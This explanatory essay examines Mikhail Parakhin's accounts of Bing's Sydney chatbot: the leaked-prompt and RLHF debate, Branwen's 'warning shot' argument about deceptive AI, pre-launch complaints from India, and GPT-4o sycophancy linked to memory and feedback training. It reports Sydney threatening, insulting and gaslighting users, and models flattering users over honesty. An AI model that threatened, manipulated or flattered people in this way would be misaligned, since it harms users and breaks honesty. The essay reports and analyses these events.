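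AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, posted the leaked text, and Parakhin replied that the real prompt would contain few-shot examples. Branwen cited this reply when he called the leaks fake. He also pointed out that the text included commands for deleting a subject from the model's knowledge or updating it. No chatbot of the time could do that in the middle of a conversation, so Sydney had presumably made up the commands.

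A commenter who had seen the rules many times disagreed. The rules had changed when Microsoft updated Bing a few days earlier, which is hard to explain if the model was reciting something it had memorised in training. The commenter also reported that the current prompt contained a sample conversation with someone labelled "Human A", which fits Parakhin's remark quite well.

Branwen conceded that the leaks weren't entirely fake, but said they were still useless to him because even if Sydney was correctly described in the rules as GPT-4, it might only have made the same guess as everyone else. The commenter replied that a partly invented text is still informative, because the parts that stay the same each time are probably real.

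The commenter had the stronger argument. Parakhin was promising "Prompt v96" on 24 February, and a company has little reason to keep revising a prompt it no longer uses. Branwen was right to warn people against trusting every detail, but his guess that fine-tuning had replaced the prompt looks wrong. He also wrote that a fine-tuned model shouldn't much need few-shot examples, yet he believed Parakhin that the prompt had them. This counts slightly against his theory, although he suggested that Microsoft might use them as a stopgap between rounds of training.

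### How the inference spread

Willison shared the comment on 19 February in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, calling it "fascinating" and saying it matched some of his suspicions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quoted it at length in *AI #1* (2023) and put "the bulk of the probability" on it. The version he quoted mentions Bird's presentation but doesn't include the passage about the silent manager on Twitter, so Parakhin's posts weren't part of the argument that convinced him. He also wrote that this kind of question was much more Branwen's speciality than his own, so his endorsement isn't independent evidence.

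Mowshowitz also quoted Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who found it "utterly bizarre that Microsoft decided to remove those guardrails". Narayanan assumed that the guardrails had once existed, whereas Branwen thought they never had, and the screenshots were consistent with both views.

The hypothesis had more influence on a debate about RLHF. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, had argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation worked nearly as well. One commenter, baffled by this, attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI development as much as a $10 billion investment in research. If he was right, people who had worked on RLHF for safety had also helped start a race. Christiano answered that he had seen only modest differences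 between text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF.

The commenter then cited Sydney as new evidence. Relying on Branwen's guesses, he wrote that Microsoft had apparently spent a few months on the next best method after RLHF, and that the resulting chatbot was "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it. Another participant accepted Branwen's account but argued that Microsoft had trained Sydney much worse than was possible with fine-tuning on good data, so its failure was weak evidence of how well the method could work. The first commenter admitted that this was plausible, but offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney without RLHF, the chatbot would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT.

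Parakhin's remark about "RLHFed models" shows that Microsoft didn't stick to fine-tuning alone, so the condition for the bet was never met. The remark fits the prediction that Microsoft would turn to RLHF, but it is also consistent with Microsoft having used RLHF from the start. By then the hypothesis had become a common explanation. When GPT-4 came out in March, a forum reader asked how a model that was supposedly better at staying within its guardrails could also be behind Bing, and another replied that Bing's version probably hadn't had RLHF.

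### From warning to bug

Branwen returned to Parakhin in his 2024 essay *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*. Some people say they will worry about deceptive or power-seeking AI once there has been a warning shot, an incident that reveals the danger without doing much harm. Branwen argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible happens, anyone who isn't already worried can call it a minor bug. Early attempts at manipulation will also tend to look incompetent, and even funny. For example, Sydney's threats to report users to the police were amusing because everyone knew it couldn't.

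Branwen cited Parakhin's attitude as an example of how people come to see a warning as "an easily-patched bug". The company patches one fault after another, and the public gets used to the chatbot's outbursts until nobody finds them alarming. He compared this to industrial accidents, where investigators often find a string of near misses that people had learned to ignore because nothing bad followed.

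The description fits Parakhin's treatment of attacks on the prompt, which he called "loopholes". It also fits his replies to alarming screenshots, if Branwen summarised them fairly. Parakhin's answer about the repeated jokes shows that he didn't think everything was easy to patch, but there is no sign that he thought the threats would be hard to patch.

Branwen wrote that none of the patches had fixed anything fundamental. As evidence that Sydney had persisted despite them, he pointed out that users could elicit a Sydney-like persona from Llama-3.1-405b, a base model that Meta released in 2024. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the model was probably trained on a great deal of web text about Sydney, and a base model can imitate any character that its training data covers well enough.

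The argument also fits poorly with Branwen's own hypothesis. If Sydney misbehaved because Microsoft had skipped RLHF, then a partial remedy already existed, and Parakhin had some reason to treat the problem as fixable. Sydney would then be a warning mainly about companies that release products too early. Branwen had drawn that lesson himself in 2023, when he wrote that large companies would ignore warnings even where there was "(sort of) a solution".

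Others doubted that the outbursts were evidence of dangerous aims. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted, argued that a model can produce the words "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without any plan behind them. On this view, Parakhin was right not to take the threats literally, although threatening users is still a serious fault in a search engine.

Branwen posted the same argument on LessWrong, where a commenter objected that smaller disasters do sometimes lead to major changes. Examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 1982 Tylenol poisonings in Chicago, which killed seven people and led to tamper-resistant packaging. Branwen replied that similar or worse events had changed very little, citing more serious nuclear accidents and the anthrax attacks in the United States, which killed almost as many people as the Tylenol poisonings. He argued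 that people call an event a warning shot only after it has had an effect. The commenter largely accepted this.

Another reader had always taken "warning shot" to mean something much larger, such as an undeniable disaster on the scale of a terrorist attack, which would warn of worse to come. This reader still expected one but wasn't sure people would learn the right lesson from it. If hackers used a rogue AI to cause a trillion dollars of damage, governments might conclude that the problem was terrorism or cybersecurity rather than AI.

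## His later accounts compared with the 2023 posts and other records

On 19 February 2023, Parakhin claimed that a year of testing had brought "literally zero negative feedback of this type" and called the way users were provoking Sydney "a genuine surprise". The tests had been mostly in India and Indonesia, and his team had been concentrating on accuracy, security and responsible-AI issues. The next day, Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping company Nomic pointed to a complaint posted on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022.

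### What Microsoft had heard before the launch

A user named Deepa Gupta posted the complaint on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, describes how Sydney turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you." Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quoted another reply: "I am perfect and superior." The forum is gone, but an archived copy of the thread survives. Fortune, which published Mollman's article, couldn't verify the conversation, and Microsoft didn't comment on it. A hoax is still unlikely, because a forger would have had to imitate Sydney's style of abuse more than two months before the public saw any of it.

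According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, Gupta also grew more aggressive as the conversation went on and swore at the chatbot. That makes the complaint more relevant to Parakhin's claim, since he said his team had missed an attack that consisted of a run of rude messages, and Gupta seems to have discovered it by accident in November.

Parakhin could still have made the claim in good faith, because Sydney was probably dull for most of the test period. Warren's article in The Verge, *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years*, reported that a few users in India and China had noticed the bot in early 2021. But people familiar with the project told him that it had "far less personality" until late 2022, some months after OpenAI had shared its new model with Microsoft. Even if nobody had commented on the older chatbot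 for a long time, that would have been very weak evidence about the newer one.

Few people in India may have used the newer model, and Microsoft at first denied that anyone had. Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times in June that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said some OpenAI employees believed the Indian tests had used an unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, replied that the tests had used no OpenAI models, and NZ Herald still carries the version of the article with that denial. After publication, Shaw reversed himself and said that Bing had run "a small flight" (a trial on a fraction of users) "that mixed in results from an early version" of GPT-4.

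A small trial produces few complaints even when something is badly wrong. Suppose 20,000 people took part, 1% of them kept going past 15 questions, and 1% of those wrote to a support forum. Microsoft would have had only two posts to find. So "zero negative feedback" would have been poor evidence of safety even if it had been true.

But forum posts may not have been the only warning. Kokotajlo, who heard this second-hand, told Roose that the deployment safety board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body meant to review new models before release, learned of the Indian tests from a series of reports that Bing was "acting strangely" toward users. If so, people on the board knew about the behaviour before the public launch. Shaw's correction addressed the use of the model and the lack of prior board review of the tests, but the part Roose quotes doesn't mention reports of strange behaviour. Nobody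 has shown that the reports reached Parakhin.

On 13 June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing to integrate an unreleased version of GPT-4 without more training. According to Warren's summary in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*, OpenAI warned that it might take time to minimise inaccurate and strange answers. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says that a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 found that OpenAI had also advised against the Indian test.

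The Journal's report doesn't contradict "literally zero", because a warning from a supplier isn't user feedback, but it does make the "genuine surprise" harder to accept. Parakhin could have been surprised by the particular attack, since nobody reported that OpenAI had predicted that rude users would confuse the model about who was speaking. As head of the product, he is less likely to have been surprised that the chatbot could behave bizarrely, unless the warning never reached him. The Journal didn't name the recipients. Its sources may also have had an interest in the story, since Sydney was an embarrassment by June and people at OpenAI had reason to say they had advised against it.

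Warren's sources said Microsoft had planned to announce the new Bing in late February but moved the event up by a couple of weeks to get ahead of Google's Bard. A few people could have tested the chatbot by arguing with it in those two weeks, though there wouldn't have been time to train away every fault.

Parakhin's reply to someone who asked which markets he meant counts in his favour. He said he had shared "a couple of old links" the day before and that it was "interesting to see the discussions". The compilation doesn't record where the links led. If he answered on the same day as his original post, he had shared them before Schmidt drew attention to Gupta's thread, so they may have led to the older discussions from 2021. Someone trying to hide complaints wouldn't usually send his followers to read what early users had written. But he had some of those discussions available and still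 wrote "literally zero", apparently without searching further.

In April 2026, Parakhin told Latent Space that early users in India had thought the chatbot was a prank with people typing the answers, and that "even they were complaining" that it was gaslighting them. Taken literally, this is the type of negative feedback he had earlier said didn't exist. The most likely explanation is that he learned of the complaints after his 2023 post and now remembers them as part of the early history. This fits the acknowledgement that Semafor reported. The day after the 2023 post, Willison used the word "gaslighting" for Gupta's thread, so Parakhin may have picked it up from the coverage.

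The order of events in the interview is a problem for this reading. Parakhin mentioned the complaints right after saying that the first Sydney ran on Turing-Megatron, which would put the complaints well before November 2022 and contradict Warren's sources about the bland early chatbot. But he was telling an anecdote at the end of an hour-long interview about e-commerce, and people often mix up the order of events in such stories. The 2023 claim was false either way, though it looks more like carelessness than a lie. He could have avoided most of the problem by writing "none that I've seen".

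### Where Sydney's personality came from

When the interviewer described Sydney's personality as something that had emerged, Parakhin corrected him. He said "it wasn't by accident", which almost nobody fully realised. His team had spent a lot of effort on "personality shaping", which he called part of his "Yandex legacy". At Yandex he had worked on Alice, a digital assistant, and learned how much personality mattered. The experiments on Sydney had taught the team to make a chatbot polite but "a little bit on edge", because that "draws people in". He said he hadn't seen anyone try quite the same thing since.

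He doesn't seem to have mentioned any of this in February 2023. He blamed the quarrels then on the model's confusion over who had said what, and explained its strange remarks about itself by saying that it had no self and no backstory. The two accounts are compatible, because a team can give a chatbot a teasing manner without deciding where the character comes from. His 2023 description of the model as "very nice by default" also fits with "polite". But anyone who had read only the 2023 posts would have concluded that Sydney's edge was a malfunction, and if the 2026 account is right, some of it was deliberate.

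Each version was convenient for Parakhin when he gave it. Admitting in February 2023 that Microsoft had made the chatbot edgy on purpose would have meant accepting blame for the threats that newspapers were reporting. By 2026, people remembered Sydney fondly, the interviewer was asking for "fun anecdotes", and the designer of a famous character could expect some credit. Still, someone could check the later account. Parakhin named Sydney's first development lead, Andrew McNamara, who was by then working at Shopify and would know whether it was true. He also limited the claim, saying the personality was "not fully" emergent.

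Milička and Bednářová (2026), two linguists at Charles University in Prague, take nearly the opposite view. In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, they write that the persona arose "rather by accident". They attribute it to a long, strange system prompt, probably combined with imperfect instruction-tuning (fine-tuning on examples of following instructions) and a badly chosen sampling method (how the system picks each next word from the model's probabilities).

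Milička and Bednářová offer this as background and didn't set out to test it. For their project, they had 12 models write 4,536 fables about animals under three conditions: no system prompt, the leaked Bing rules, and only the words "You are Sydney". One result does bear on the origin of the persona. Sydney tended to repeat nearly identical phrases, as in Gupta's thread, and they attribute this to the sampling. Yet they found the same habit in a fable by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model that had no such sampling problem and was given only the three-word prompt. The newer model had presumably learned the style from the many Sydney transcripts on the web. This doesn't refute their explanation of the original Sydney's repetition, but it means that repetition alone isn't enough to show what caused it.

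They also write that the leaked prompt can't recreate the original Sydney on the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 available to them, since Microsoft used other versions. If the prompt isn't enough, part of the personality must have come from the model or from how Microsoft trained it. "Personality shaping" and "imperfect instruction-tuning" could therefore describe the same work. For example, a team that wrote a few thousand slightly cheeky sample dialogues would say it had created a character, while a linguist who saw that character insult people would call the training imperfect.

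Deliberate edginess could also have made the unplanned hostility more likely. Suppose the designers want an occasional barbed remark and choose a 3% chance per reply. In a three-turn conversation, the chance of at least one barb is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%, and the user will probably find it charming. Over 15 turns, the chance rises to 37%, compared with only 3% for a blander chatbot with a 0.2% chance per reply. After the first barb, the model tends to continue the pattern, which the designers didn't intend and wouldn't have seen if they mostly tested short conversations.

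This would also help to explain how the arguments began, which was the weak point of Parakhin's 2023 account. A chatbot trained to be a little provocative needs less prompting from the user to start an argument. It might insist, with some attitude, on the wrong year to someone who only wanted to see *Avatar*.

The timing is harder to reconcile with Warren's sources, who said that the early Sydney had very little personality. If Parakhin's team had been shaping its personality since the early Indian tests, it should have had more. Perhaps Turing-Megatron was too weak a model to keep up a character through a conversation, or perhaps the team did most of this work late in 2022. Much of the personality people noticed may also have come with OpenAI's model, and Parakhin may now be crediting his team with it. Sample dialogues or design notes from 2022 would settle the question, but Microsoft hasn't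 published any.

In 2026 Parakhin repeated his earlier account that Sydney began on Turing-Megatron, with no OpenAI model under it. Microsoft's phrase "earlier models" is consistent with this but doesn't confirm the name. On the later Indian tests, his 2023 account of "gradual iterations" was more accurate than Shaw's flat denial 16 months later, because Microsoft had been mixing an OpenAI model into the older service before the launch.

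### Memory profiles and sycophancy

In late April 2025 Parakhin, by then at Shopify, posted about a different fault. OpenAI had just released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Parakhin traced the flattery to memory, the feature that lets a chatbot keep notes about a user between conversations. "When we were first shipping Memory", he wrote, the plan was to let people see and edit their profiles, but people were "ridiculously sensitive". When told they had narcissistic tendencies, they answered "No I do not!", and the team had to hide the profiles. He gave this as the reason for "this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF".

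He admitted that he was no tougher than anyone else. He had argued with his team about hiding the profiles until they showed him his own, which he said "triggered me something awful".

Readers disagreed about which chatbot he meant. Willison (2025) quoted the passage about profiles under the label "talking about Bing". *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves*, in The Decoder, described the posts as being about ChatGPT, and also wrongly placed Parakhin at Spotify instead of Shopify. Willison was almost certainly right about the part he quoted, because Parakhin wrote "we" and "my team", and the team he had led was at Microsoft, not OpenAI. But Willison's quotation stops before the sentence about RLHF. In that sentence, "this batch" most naturally means the new ChatGPT, since Parakhin was writing in the week when users were complaining about GPT-4o.

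Parakhin was therefore reporting from experience when he said that Microsoft's users hated their profiles, but he was probably guessing that OpenAI had trained its model to flatter people for the same reason. Microsoft and OpenAI worked closely together, so it may have been an informed guess. The Decoder's headline presents this claim as an established fact about ChatGPT.

It also isn't clear from the guess why anyone would need to train the model to flatter people once the profile was hidden and they could no longer read it. One possible reason is that the model still receives the profile as input. If a user asks why a friend has stopped calling, a model with "has narcissistic tendencies" in its notes might give an unwelcome answer. Raters or users would mark that answer down, and RLHF would train the model to give answers more flattering than the evidence supports. Parakhin may have meant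 something like this, but he didn't say so.

OpenAI gave its own explanation twice within a week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it wrote that the update had combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked good separately. One of them added the thumbs ratings as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

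Giving more weight to user feedback can make a reward favor flattery over honesty. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.84 to 0.66. If they count for 50%, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.60. The change comes at about 36%, and developers could pass that point without wanting a sycophantic model.

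Parakhin and OpenAI both say that people dislike hearing unflattering things, and that training on their reactions makes the model less likely to say them. Parakhin describes the flattery as a deliberate response to a known problem with offended users, whereas OpenAI describes it as a side effect that the company failed to notice. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions hidden profiles. In the second post, OpenAI said only that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, and that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

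OpenAI had an obvious reason to describe GPT-4o's sycophancy as an accident rather than a decision. But in its second post it made admissions that a purely defensive account would have left out. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", and the company released it anyway because the ratings and trial results were good. Its release process also had no test for sycophancy. The post is better evidence about GPT-4o than Parakhin's one sentence, because OpenAI could look at the training run and, as far as anyone knows, Parakhin had no access to it.

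His claims about the remedy were better supported. He wrote that once a model has learned to be sycophantic "it stays that way", and that turning memory off and on "doesn't change the model". OpenAI reduced much of the damage overnight with a new system prompt, but it still had to restore the previous version of the model. Parakhin added that keeping a second, franker model was "too expensive", a capacity argument like the one he had made about Bing's turn limits.

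However, memory can change a model's behaviour without changing the model. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this at MIT and Penn State in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American college students each held one continuous conversation with a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 queries. The researchers then had five models give personal advice with no information about the user and with various kinds of context, including the student's conversation or a memory profile. Another language model scored the advice by checking whether each reply found any fault with the person asking, a method adapted from earlier work on Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum.

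Memory profiles increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, the profile made no significant difference, but the full conversation increased agreement by 25%. GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly with either. Some of the effect didn't depend on information about the user, because synthetic conversations also made Llama 4 Scout 15% and Gemini 9% more agreeable. Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports Jain's suggestion that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

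These results support Parakhin's general suspicion that memory and flattery are connected, though the mechanism is different. He claimed that people's reactions to their profiles led a company to retrain its model. Jain and colleagues gave profiles to finished models, without retraining them, and measured the difference. For three of the five models, switching memory off should therefore reduce the flattery, even though it doesn't change the weights. GPT-4o wasn't among the five, and 38 students are a small group from which to generalise about hundreds of millions of users.

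The study also doesn't test Parakhin's story about the offended users. The students judged what two of the models had inferred about their political views, and found GPT 4.1 Mini at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude in 45%. But the researchers asked them whether the descriptions were right, not whether they minded them, and a political label is less likely to offend than a diagnosis of narcissism.
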